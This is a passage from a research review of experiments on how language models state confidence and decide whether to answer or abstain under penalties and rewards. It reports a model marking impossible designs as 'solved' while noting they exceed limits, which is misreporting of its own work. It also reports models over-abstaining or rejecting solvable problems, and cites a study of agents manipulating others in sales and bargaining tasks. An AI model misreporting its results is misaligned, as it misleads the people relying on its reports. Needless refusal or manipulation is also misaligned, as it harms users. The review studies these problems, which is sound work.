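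Not all of the improvement fits this explanation. GPT-4o-mini worked out expected values in only 10% of its separate decisions on GPQA, yet its score rose from −4.33 to −0.97. It may just have become more cautious. With payoffs of 8 and −1, where it should always have answered, its score fell from 0.32 when the prompt did not mention payoffs to 0.14 with separate requests. The exam prompts also began by telling the model to answer the question, and the gambling prompts did not, so that instruction may explain some of the difference between exams and gambles.

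Separating the steps did not correct inflated confidence either. With separate requests, GPT-4o scored −0.05 on GPQA at a penalty of 8 but −1.12 at a penalty of 4. A smaller penalty should never leave a good decision-maker worse off. GPT-4o was probably between 80% and 89% confident in many answers, enough to submit them at the smaller penalty but not at the larger one. Only about half of its answers were right. Its confidence was off by 31 percentage points on average, which fits this explanation.

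Confidence was better calibrated when the model was given only the letter of its chosen option, without the reasoning behind it. This version also gave the better final score in 10 of 12 comparisons. Rereading its own argument seems to have raised the model's confidence without making its answer more likely to be right.

Two reasoning models from January 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the same difficulty on GPQA. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, stating the payoffs changed o3-mini's score from −1.69 to −1.74 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.68 to −1.41. Using separate requests raised the scores to −0.52 and −0.23. Both were still below zero, so general caution could explain these gains. Wang and colleagues also found that many of the decisions newer models made did not follow from their stated confidence.

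### A penalty test on models in use in October 2026

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested a stated penalty on much newer models, though with a different kind of question. Yang and Wang wrote engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks, half of them impossible because the load would collapse the beam or the speed would burst the disk. The right response to an impossible problem was "cannot solve". The ordinary prompt allowed this reply but did not warn that some problems were impossible. A second prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, deducted 9 for a wrong one and gave 0 for "cannot solve", so a model could expect to gain points by answering only if it was more than 90% confident.

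With the penalty, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks instead of 5, and Claude Opus 5 rejected all 18 instead of 9. Neither rejected any of the 18 possible disks, so both had become better at choosing what to decline, not merely more cautious. Only the Opus 4.8 result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. By contrast, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of the 20 possible beams with the penalty and none without it.

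The experiment used only one penalty, and the new prompt also drew attention to the option of declining, so either change could have produced the improvement. A prompt that described the same option but set the penalty to zero would help separate the two effects. Spotting an impossible problem also differs from knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, although a model has to act on its doubts in both cases.

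Opus 5 failed in a similar way to the models two years older that Wu and colleagues had tested. When asked for full solutions to a new set of 40 impossible designs, it marked 21 as "solved". When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it correctly rejected all 40 and accepted all 40 possible designs. In 10 of the 21 replies marked "solved", Opus 5 had also written that the load or speed was over the limit.

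The strongest models did not need a stated penalty to reject impossible problems. Under the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 they received, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69, with no false alarms. But this skill does not seem to carry over to factual questions. In the same month, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 50% on such questions for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra.

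## Rewarding "I don't know" and changing how it is offered

Besides changing the stakes, a prompt that states a penalty usually permits the model to abstain, supplies the words for doing so, and suggests that some questions are hard. When Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far more impossible disks under a penalty, for example, the new prompt also drew attention to the reply "cannot solve". To find out whether the penalty or the wording caused such a change, an experimenter has to vary each while holding the other fixed.

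### Paying for "I don't know"

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the points on offer. It used PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions, many of them on little-known subjects. The prompt announced the points for right and wrong answers, asked the model for its confidence, and let it reply "I don't know". Some versions added a reward for that reply. After every "I don't know", the model had to give its best guess, so the researchers could see exactly which answers it had withheld, something Hampton could only estimate for his monkeys.

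With a reward *r* for abstaining and a penalty *L* for errors, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds (*r* + *L*)/(1 + *L*). The table shows the coverage of GPT-5-mini, run with minimal reasoning.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above (no penalty) | Coverage (no penalty) | Answering pays above (penalty of 1) | Coverage (penalty of 1) |
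|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 0% | 88% | 50% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 77% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 76% | 70% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 74% | 90% | 65% |

Introducing a reward of 0.2 for "I don't know" cut coverage by 11 points without a penalty and by 16 points with one. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 cut it by only 3 or 4 points more, although the confidence needed to justify answering rose from 20% to 80% without a penalty and from 60% to 90% with one. Even that small drop may mean little, because multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000, which should change nothing, moved coverage by up to 5 points.

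The existence of a reward therefore mattered much more than its size. But the prompts without a reward left out the clause about points for "I don't know" instead of stating that it earned 0. Adding the reward also added a second mention of the reply and listed it among the normal outcomes, so some of the 11- or 16-point difference may be due to the wording. A prompt that announced 0 points for "I don't know" would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the wording.

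The table also shows whether a model responds the same way to equivalent payoffs. A reward of 0.8 with no penalty and a reward of 0.6 with a penalty of 1 both imply a threshold of 80%, but GPT-5-mini's coverage was 74% in the first case and 68% in the second. It seems to have responded to the penalty itself, not just the threshold. The older GPT-4o mini had nearly the same coverage in both cases, at 61% and 62%.

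Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs. The last column of the next table gives GPT-5-mini's sensitivity (d′), calculated from the shares of wrong and right answers it withheld.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Not mentioned | 50% | 25% | 4% | 1.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% | 1.2 |
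| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% | 1.3 |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% | 1.3 |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never | 78% | 32% | 1.2 |

Making the reward for abstaining 100 times larger strongly affected abstention, while making the penalty 100 times larger had no visible effect. This is the basis for the conclusion that abstention is far more sensitive to the reward than to the penalty. But GPT-5-mini did not respond properly to either incentive. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the best policy was never to answer, yet the model still answered two thirds of the questions it could get right.

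The model's sensitivity, or how well it told its right answers from its wrong ones, stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 throughout. The payoffs changed how much doubt it took to make the model abstain. Zong and colleagues report that the reward improved the quality of abstention, because the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld rose from 0.21 to 0.38. That measure also rises when a model with a very lax criterion adopts a moderate one, which is enough to explain the change here.

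Instructions with no points attached had effects at least as large. In one version, the researchers kept the payoffs the same and added five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. GPT-5-mini's coverage fell from 69% to 56%, about three times the effect of raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the principles did more than the reward to improve the models' choice of which answers to withhold.

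The most drastic result came from a prompt that only told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly did not know, and then to give a best guess. The prompt included no payoffs, principles or request for a confidence level. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite said "I don't know" to 30% of the questions, GPT-5-mini to 71%, and Llama 3 8B to 99.8%. Because the model still gives a guess, saying "I don't know" has less of a downside than in ordinary use, which may have raised all three rates.

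### The line that raised abstention from 20% to 91%

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the independent researcher Dongsun Moon varied both the points and the wording in one design. The main experiment used four small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of its later training. These 12 versions answered 500 short factual questions, half from PopQA and half from the quiz collection TriviaQA.

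The scoring rule, which stated a threshold and gave a matching reward for abstaining, was the one Kalai and colleagues had used with four leading models. Half of the prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model abstained. The first four rows are the finished versions of the four main models, and the last two are larger models that Moon tested for comparison.

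| Model | Rule at 50%, no line | Rule at 90%, no line | Line, no rule | Line and rule at 50% | Line and rule at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 94 |
| Mean of all 12 versions | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |

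Adding the line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91% when the threshold was 75%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered mean abstention by 0.8 points. A researcher who had tested only the prompt with the line and a 90% threshold would have seen 92% abstention and might have concluded that the stakes strongly affected the models' behavior.

With the line but no rule, the models abstained on 54% of the questions. Adding a rule raised this above 90%, whatever its threshold. GPT-5-mini similarly responded to the presence of a reward but hardly to its size. Moon suggests this could reconcile the two studies, since the threshold in this rule is also the reward for abstaining.

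Other changes of wording also show how little the number mattered. With the threshold fixed at 75%, the model abstained 24% of the time when the rule was stated as points gained and lost, 35% when a paraphrase told it to reply "I don't know", and 10% when another told it only to abstain. It abstained most often, 55% of the time, when it was given permission to say "I don't know" without any threshold or points.

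The "I abstain" line both names a way to abstain and forbids any reply other than an answer or an abstention. The naming, rather than the restriction, probably raised abstention. When Moon asked only for a short reply, abstention fell to 9%, whereas permission to say "I don't know" raised it without restricting the format.

A small part of the jump may come from how abstentions were counted. Another language model graded the replies and counted vague ones as abstentions, even if the tested model never said it was abstaining. If only replies that openly declined in their first sentence were counted, the rate without the line would be about 14% instead of 20%. The line removed this ambiguity, but a 6-point difference does not change the overall result.

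With the line, the models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions and got 81% to 84% of those right, compared with about 47% when they had to answer everything. They had clearly withheld their weaker answers, but they had also withheld many correct ones. At a threshold of 50%, equivalent to a penalty of 1, their choices earned about 5 points per 100 questions. Moon found that answering only when P(True), rescaled to match the models' actual accuracy, was above 50% would have earned about 18.

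### Whether the models were just very unsure

The models may have taken the threshold into account even though abstention stayed flat at 92%. If a model believes that nearly every answer has less than a 50% chance of being right, it should abstain at 50%, 75% and 90% alike. Moon takes this explanation seriously, and some evidence supports it. With the line, the models' decisions were inconsistent across thresholds on only 2% of questions on average. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 50%. When it had to answer those questions, it got only 32% of them right, so a very pessimistic view of its chances would have been roughly right.

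But the models did not report such pessimism. In nine of the 12 versions, at least 84% of the stated confidence levels were 90% or higher. These reports came from separate conversations in which the model had been told never to abstain, so its choices may have been based on a different estimate. That explanation assumes the model has one estimate for reports and another for choices.

A second difficulty is that, at the same threshold of 50%, the same models abstained on 24% of the questions without the line and 93% with it. A model that followed the rule and whose beliefs stayed fixed would abstain at the same rate in both cases. Either the line made the models doubt their answers, or they failed to apply the threshold in at least one format.

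Very low confidence also fits poorly with the results for the models that had room to abstain more. Four of the comparison models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, abstained on between 38% and 66% of the questions with the line, and raising the threshold from 50% to 90% added at most 3.4 points. Such a small increase could still be reasonable if few of their confidence levels lay between 50% and 90%, as with the informed model in the earlier worked example. For the 12 main versions, well-calibrated confidence would not have had that gap. Their rescaled P(True) was above 50% on 46% of the questions, above 75% on 17%, and above 90% on 4%, so a model acting on it would have answered far fewer questions as the threshold rose.

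Without the line, low confidence cannot explain the results. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have increased abstention. On 40% of its questions, OLMo 3 made decisions that no fixed beliefs could justify, such as abstaining at 50% and answering at 90%. It was also inconsistent at a single threshold. When Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions, with some randomness in word choice, the model made the same decision all five times on only 45 questions. Many of its reversals may therefore be close decisions that a small change in the prompt could reverse.

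### Supplying the probability of being right

A model might abstain at the same rate when the incentives change because it estimates its chance of being right poorly or because it uses a faulty decision rule. Moon's probe, described earlier, separates these causes by telling the model the probability that its answer is correct. The model then only has to compare two numbers in the prompt. It doesn't need to have or access information about its own errors, or to produce a well-scaled estimate.

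Moon used seven probabilities from 20% to 95%. At 70%, for example, a model following the rule should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. At 95% it should answer in both cases, and at 20% it should abstain in both. The score is the drop in the model's tendency to answer at probabilities where the higher threshold should change the decision, minus the drop at probabilities where it should not. Without this subtraction, a model that just became more cautious on seeing "90%" would appear to be following the rule.

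The 12 main versions averaged only 0.04 out of 1. OLMo 3, which scored 0.09, became more likely than not to answer at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 50%, at 64% when it was 75%, and at 68% when it was 90%. This switching point rose with the threshold, but only by about a third as much. OLMo 3's decisions depended almost entirely on the stated probability and very little on its own P(True), so its low score suggests a faulty decision rule. The evidence is less clear for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, whose decisions depended about as much on their own P(True) as on the stated probability.

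Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, both above the 0.30 cutoff that Moon had set in advance as a sign that a model was applying the threshold. But when the models answered real questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

The most likely reason is that the probe gives the model an estimate of its chances of being right. On a real question, the model has to form that estimate itself and compare it with the threshold, usually without writing it down. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models from 2024, which made much better decisions when they had already stated their confidence in response to an earlier request. A model may be able to apply a rule to a number in the prompt but not to an estimate that exists only in its internal activity.

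Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did have informative estimates to apply the rule to. Their P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones with a discrimination of 0.88 and 0.85, respectively. At a threshold of 75%, equivalent to a penalty of 3, withholding answers according to rescaled P(True) would have earned Qwen3-14B about 24 points per 100 questions, compared with the 10 it earned through its own choices with the line. For Phi-4, the figures are about 21 and 6. Both models also seem to have had a workable rule, but not to have applied it to their estimates. However, their probe scores come from only 20 questions each.

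### Larger models and better prompts

The study uses only short factual questions and mostly tests models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, though a few have up to 32 billion. Its 12 main versions come from four models with overlapping training data, so they are not 12 independent tests. Moon worked alone, and the evidence that most of the hypotheses came before the results is Moon's own record, though an outside timestamp shows that the plan existed before the grading.

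Larger models may well behave differently. In each of the three families that allowed a comparison, the larger model scored higher on the probe. OLMo 2, for example, scored 0.01 at 7 billion parameters and 0.25 at 32 billion. Moon also gave the four main finished models 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, with the rule worded as in Kalai and colleagues' experiment and without the added line. None abstained detectably more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%, whereas the four leading models in the original experiment generally did abstain more as the threshold rose. Since the wording was the same, the difference probably lies in the models.

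A single badly suited prompt can also make a model seem unresponsive to the stakes. Kumaran and colleagues took a prompt that made GPT-4o abstain and tried it on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma abstained on less than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on an average of only 34% above that. They then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, where a model should answer only if it is certain. With the most effective paraphrase, Gemma abstained more often as the threshold rose.

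That result qualifies Moon's, because the number did have an effect with the right wording. It also shows how much an experimenter's choice of wording can change the result. Kumaran and colleagues chose the paraphrase that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold, which is reasonable for studying how abstention works once it occurs. But that choice makes the rate at that threshold a poor guide to how Gemma responds to a typical prompt. A fair estimate of its response to the stakes would average over many wordings, including those with which the number has no effect.

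### Adding an option to a list

The simplest way to let a model abstain on a multiple-choice or true-or-false test is to add an option for it. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) 1,000 true-or-false logic puzzles, all with definite answers, and then added the option "Unknown". The models chose "Unknown" on about 35% of the puzzles, and their average accuracy fell from 79% to 59%. Adding the same option to ordinary four-option questions had little effect.

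The models chose the extra option almost as often when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with a meaningless word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". One model's response described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". When the researchers removed the extra option and repeated the puzzles on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

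Ling and colleagues conclude that this abstention is a bias and not an inability, but their figures support a milder conclusion. If the models knew some of the answers to the puzzles they had declined and guessed the rest with even odds, an accuracy of 66% means that they knew only about a third. They were right on roughly 91% of the puzzles they still answered when "Unknown" was available. The option made them abstain too often for a test with no penalty for wrong answers, but they were much less reliable on the puzzles they declined than on the ones they answered.

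Choosing "Unknown" may also not have been abstention. In a logic puzzle, the word can mean that the premises do not settle the answer, which is a claim about the puzzle rather than about the model. When asked why they had chosen it, the models cited the puzzle rather than their own limits in 95% to 100% of cases. Many of these replies may be wrong answers to a logic problem, which would also explain why the option had so little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

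How often a model picks an extra option depends on its training. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to questions that always had a right answer, and tested 17 versions of very small models. On one set of science questions, the versions chose it between 1.5% and 86.5% of the time. The version that chose it most lost 49 points of accuracy when the option was added, so it was choosing it on questions it would otherwise have got right.

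*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* compared two instructions on multiple-choice questions that never included the right option. One told the model to abstain if it was unsure, and the other to abstain if none of the choices was correct. According to Moon's summary, the instruction to abstain had a larger effect than the size of the penalty. But the penalties were too small to give a model much reason to abstain, so they were unlikely to have the larger effect. The second instruction also reveals that the right option may be missing, so a model may abstain more because of that hint and not only because it is allowed to decline.

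### Reminders and praise as incentives

The size of a reward often has little effect on models, but a stated payoff can guide their choices when the prompt contains everything needed to work out the best action. When Wu and colleagues offered models pure gambles, the models nearly always declined bets they could not win.

Incentives that do not change the best action appear to do much less. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) placed AI agents in six simulated tasks, such as bargaining, sales and sorting an inbox, to measure how far they would manipulate others. Incentives that restated a goal the agent already had, such as a reminder of how its performance would be measured, had almost no effect. The paper recommends changing the task or the reward signal instead of adding such reminders to a prompt. But a reminder gives the agent no new reason to act differently, so this result is weak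 evidence about penalties that do change the best action.

Praise in a prompt may work more like an instruction than a reward. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B arithmetic and calendar problems under two prompts, one that praised caution and one that praised confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 3 or 4 of 24 replies under the cautious prompt and in 1 of 24 under the confident one. With more reasoning, it solved 19 of the 24 problems under the cautious prompt and 16 under the confident one, but with less reasoning it solved 15 under both. Differences of two or three replies could easily be chance. Even if they are real, they cannot show that the praise worked as a reward, because praising hedging also tells the model to hedge.

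## Comparing stated confidence with choices

Comparing a model's choices with its stated confidence can help show why it keeps answering whatever the penalty. Two studies that appeared within two months of each other made this comparison and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Wang and colleagues concluded that models know how uncertain they are but don't act on it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, concluded that models act sensibly on their estimates of how likely they are to succeed, but that these estimates are too high.

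### Penalties of up to 100 points

In a test called RiskEval, Wang and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions from three sets of increasing difficulty, GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam. In the prompt, they described the model as "a careful expert test-taker", listed the points for right answers, wrong answers and "ABSTAIN", and asked for the model's best answer and its confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the confidence threshold for answering ranged from 9% to 99%, though the prompt never mentioned a threshold.

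Stated confidence and abstention both barely changed across this range. At penalties of up to 5, most decisions agreed with the stated confidence, largely because it was usually above the threshold. At penalties of 10 or more, decisions on the two harder sets often disagreed with the stated confidence, because the threshold was now above most of the confidence levels and the models kept answering.

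### The scores on Humanity's Last Exam

We can say that the models had knowledge they did not use only if using their stated confidence would have improved their scores. Wang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored if it had submitted an answer only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. The table shows results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured within ten bands of confidence. Scores are points per question, divided by 1 + L so that they can be compared across penalties.

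| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error (points) | Score from its own choices | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 48 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | 47 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 58 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 50 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | 82 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
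| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 73 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which is better than every figure in the last two columns and the corresponding figures for the other four models. GPT-5-mini would have improved from −0.537 to −0.087 by following its stated confidence, but at a penalty of 10, a score of −0.087 still means losing almost a point per question. Even when the models said they were more than 91% sure, they were wrong so often that answering scored worse than abstaining.

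The improvement itself is weak evidence that a model knows its limits, because withholding a random 84% of GPT-5-mini's answers would also have raised its expected score to −0.087. GPT-5-nano's score came closest to zero because its stated confidence was so low that the rule withheld nearly all its answers.

The confidence levels contained some information about which answers were right. If DeepSeek-V3.2-Think was overconfident in every band, its figures imply that it got about 29% of its answers right. As Wang and colleagues dropped its least confident answers step by step, its accuracy on the remaining answers averaged 43%, so its wrong answers tended to have lower confidence. In terms of the five conditions for an honest admission, the model had some information and could report it, but its confidence levels were badly calibrated.

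The evidence that at least some models ignored the stakes is stronger. Wang and colleagues measured how far each model's confidence was on the wrong side of the threshold, counting correct decisions as zero. The average was 37 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, the clearest case, but only 2.5 for Qwen3-Next-Think. Qwen3-Next-Think still lost heavily, mostly because it was very confident in wrong answers.

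GPQA Diamond provides better evidence of unused knowledge. GPT-5-mini's calibration error there was only 9 points, and following its stated confidence at penalties of 10 and above would have raised its score from −0.181 to 0.007. Withholding answers at random cannot turn a negative expected score positive, so the answers it was more confident in must have been more reliable than the rest. Gemini-3-Flash would also have reached 0.007, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Think 0.002. These margins are tiny, and on this 198-question set, two more errors at each penalty would have eliminated them.

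The difference between the two sets fits a broader pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. Because Humanity's Last Exam is difficult, it is useful for finding models that answer when they shouldn't, but poorly suited to showing that their reports of doubt are accurate.

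### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

In one experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming problems before trying to solve them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave higher estimates to the problems they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

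In the experiment on decisions, the model played a software contractor who received nine job offers in a row. Each accepted job earned $1 if the code worked and lost $1 if it failed. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then replied "YES" to accept or "NO" to decline. It could see its earlier decisions and their results. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences, drawing half the jobs from problems that all the models had solved and half from problems that none had. Accepting every job or declining every job would therefore earn nothing on average, and perfect choices would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

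Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer offers as its losses mounted, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, although its stated estimates separated solvable from unsolvable jobs no better than before. In signal detection theory, this is a change in criterion without a change in sensitivity. GPT-4.1 changed little and earned roughly nothing. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, even after seeing that they had failed about half of the jobs they accepted.

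Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the decisions made sense given the estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the cut-off in the model's estimates that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They also used the cut-offs to work out how much each model seemed to value money. For example, a model whose cut-off is 80% when it has earned nothing must be indifferent between declining and taking an 80% chance of winning a dollar with a 20% chance of losing one. If winning a dollar is worth 1 unit to it, losing one must be worth −4, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. All the models appeared risk-averse in this sense.

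Their conclusion that the models are approximately rational needs some qualification:

- The cut-offs came from the decisions they explain. A model that accepted every offer would fit perfectly, with a cut-off below all its estimates.
- The model wrote its estimate just before its decision, in the same reply, so it could make the decision agree with a number already on the page.
- The prompt told the model to decline any contract on which it was not confident, and to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. The apparent aversion to risk may partly be obedience to these instructions.
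- A model that has seen its "80%" jobs fail half the time has good reason to demand more than 80% before accepting another. It could be discounting its own inflated estimates without being averse to risk at all.

If a model discounts its estimates in this way, it has a better idea of its chances than it reports. Sonnet 3.5 could also tell many good jobs from bad ones before it began to profit from doing so. The experiment is strong evidence that the reported estimates were too high, but weaker evidence that the models had no better idea of their chances.

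### How far the two studies conflict

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they apply different standards. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence is above 60%, regardless of the penalty. Barkan and colleagues would call it consistent, because a single cut-off explains all its decisions. But Wang and colleagues would say it fails at a penalty of 10, because it answers when its confidence is between 60% and 91% and should abstain.

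Barkan and colleagues also never changed the stakes. Their contracts won or lost a dollar, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1. Wang and colleagues also found that most choices agreed with stated confidence at penalties that small. Offering the same contracts with losses of $10 and $100 would show whether the cut-offs rise with the size of the loss, as they should.

Several other differences could matter. A contractor deciding whether to take a job only has to make that decision, whereas an exam candidate asked for a "best answer" has a reason to give one. Wu, Tam and colleagues similarly found that models declined hopeless bets in a pure gamble but not in an exam. Whether the model has already produced an answer may also affect its confidence. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of long software tasks, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident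 as they worked. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues turned off reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the problem privately before estimating its chances.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how models respond to different descriptions of the same payoffs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The prompts described the payoffs as a probability threshold, as how much worse one kind of error is than the other, or as a bet. For example, acting when the probability is above 20% is equivalent to taking a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1.

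Smolin and Wilder used each model's responses to estimate the degree of belief at which the model was equally likely to act or not. This threshold stayed close to the instructed one under all three descriptions for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they show. Qwen3 32B and the very small Gemma 3 4B followed instructions less closely, and their thresholds depended on the description. Models often required a higher probability when acting meant placing a bet.

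Newer models can therefore adjust their decisions to stated stakes, which makes the flat results in RiskEval seem less likely to be permanent. But Smolin and Wilder asked about patients, players and experiments, not about the models' own answers. Their thresholds also ranged only from 5% to 33%, whereas RiskEval's most revealing ones were above 90%. A model might follow instructions about when to test a patient and still be unable to withhold an answer to an exam question.

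Another method compares reports with choices without assuming that a model cares about points. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a medical decision about the same patient in another. If the reported probability contains everything the model uses to judge the diagnosis, adding the decision to the report should not improve a prediction of the true diagnosis. Adding it did improve the prediction, so the models had relevant information they had not reported, though the improvement was small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that, for the best models, a single reported probability predicted other responses over 90% as well as all the remaining responses together did.

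A model's stated confidence can still conflict with its choices when it has to act over several steps. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence models reported in ordinary question-and-answer tests with their behaviour in interactive settings. According to the summary in *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), models' actions often contradicted their reported confidence when they bet on prediction markets, decided whether to use a tool, or responded to a user who challenged them.

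### Delegating a question to a teammate

If a model's reports of its confidence are unreliable, an experimenter can study its choices instead, as researchers have to with monkeys. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models play a game in which they could answer each question themselves or pass it to a teammate. The goal was for the two to get as many right as possible between them. Before the game, each model saw 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate had answered each correctly. A separate test showed which game questions the model could answer on its own.

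Suppose the model and its teammate each get half the questions right. If the model delegates at random, the team will also get half right. If it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong, the team will get 75% right, because the teammate answers half of those correctly. The teammate's accuracy is the threshold for delegating. If the teammate is right 70% of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 70%.

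Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates, so they responded to a threshold they had to infer. It is harder to establish whether they delegated the right questions, since a model might simply recognise difficult topics. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, question length and similar features, and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many of the 17 models still tended to answer the questions they had got right before, but the correlation was weak, at most 0.3 where 1 is perfect.

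Correctness is a crude measure of doubt, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. When Ackerman instead measured doubt by how widely a model spread its probability over the multiple-choice options, the correlation with the models' choices rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model. The choices therefore reflected some of the model's uncertainty. In another version, the model had to choose between answering and delegating before it gave any answer. The effect shrank but generally remained, so competition between a possible answer and the word for "delegate" does not fully explain it.

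Better self-knowledge did not lead to much better teamwork. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than its more accurate member did alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Some models tended not to delegate even to a teammate who had got every earlier question right. OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering, which Ackerman attributes to their training. This tendency may have hidden some of what they knew about their limits.

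Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. In most cases, their decisions to delegate tracked the spread of their answer probabilities more closely than their reported confidence did, and tracked superficial signs of difficulty less closely. When an option to pass replaced the teammate, and models gained or lost a point for answering, their choices depended more on how hard the question would be for people in general. For these models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, a well-designed choice revealed more about their self-assessment than a direct question did.

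### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, proposed a single score for how useful a model's stated confidence would be to someone deciding whether to accept its answers. They call it the Behavioral Alignment Score. It imagines a user who accepts an answer whenever the stated confidence, *s*, is at least the threshold *t*, and averages the user's gains and losses over every threshold from 0 to 1. A right answer earns 1 point at each threshold up to *s*, so it contributes *s* to the score. A wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) at each of those thresholds, and adding up the losses gives

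score for a wrong answer = *s* + ln(1 − *s*).

A wrong answer loses about 0.2 points at 50% confidence, 1.4 at 90% and 3.6 at 99%. If a model states confidence *s* and its true chance of being right is *p*, its expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). This is highest when *s* equals *p*, so a model does best on average by reporting its confidence honestly and accurately. A model that states zero confidence in every answer scores 0.

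Of the three imaginary models from the start of the report, Model C, whose confidence was calibrated and partly informative, scores highest on this measure, at 0.25. Model A, whose confidence was 50% on every answer, scores 0.15. Model B's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it scores −0.21 because its confidence in its wrong answers was 90%. Correcting the scale of Model B's confidence would bring its score close to 0.5, the maximum for a model that gets half its answers right.

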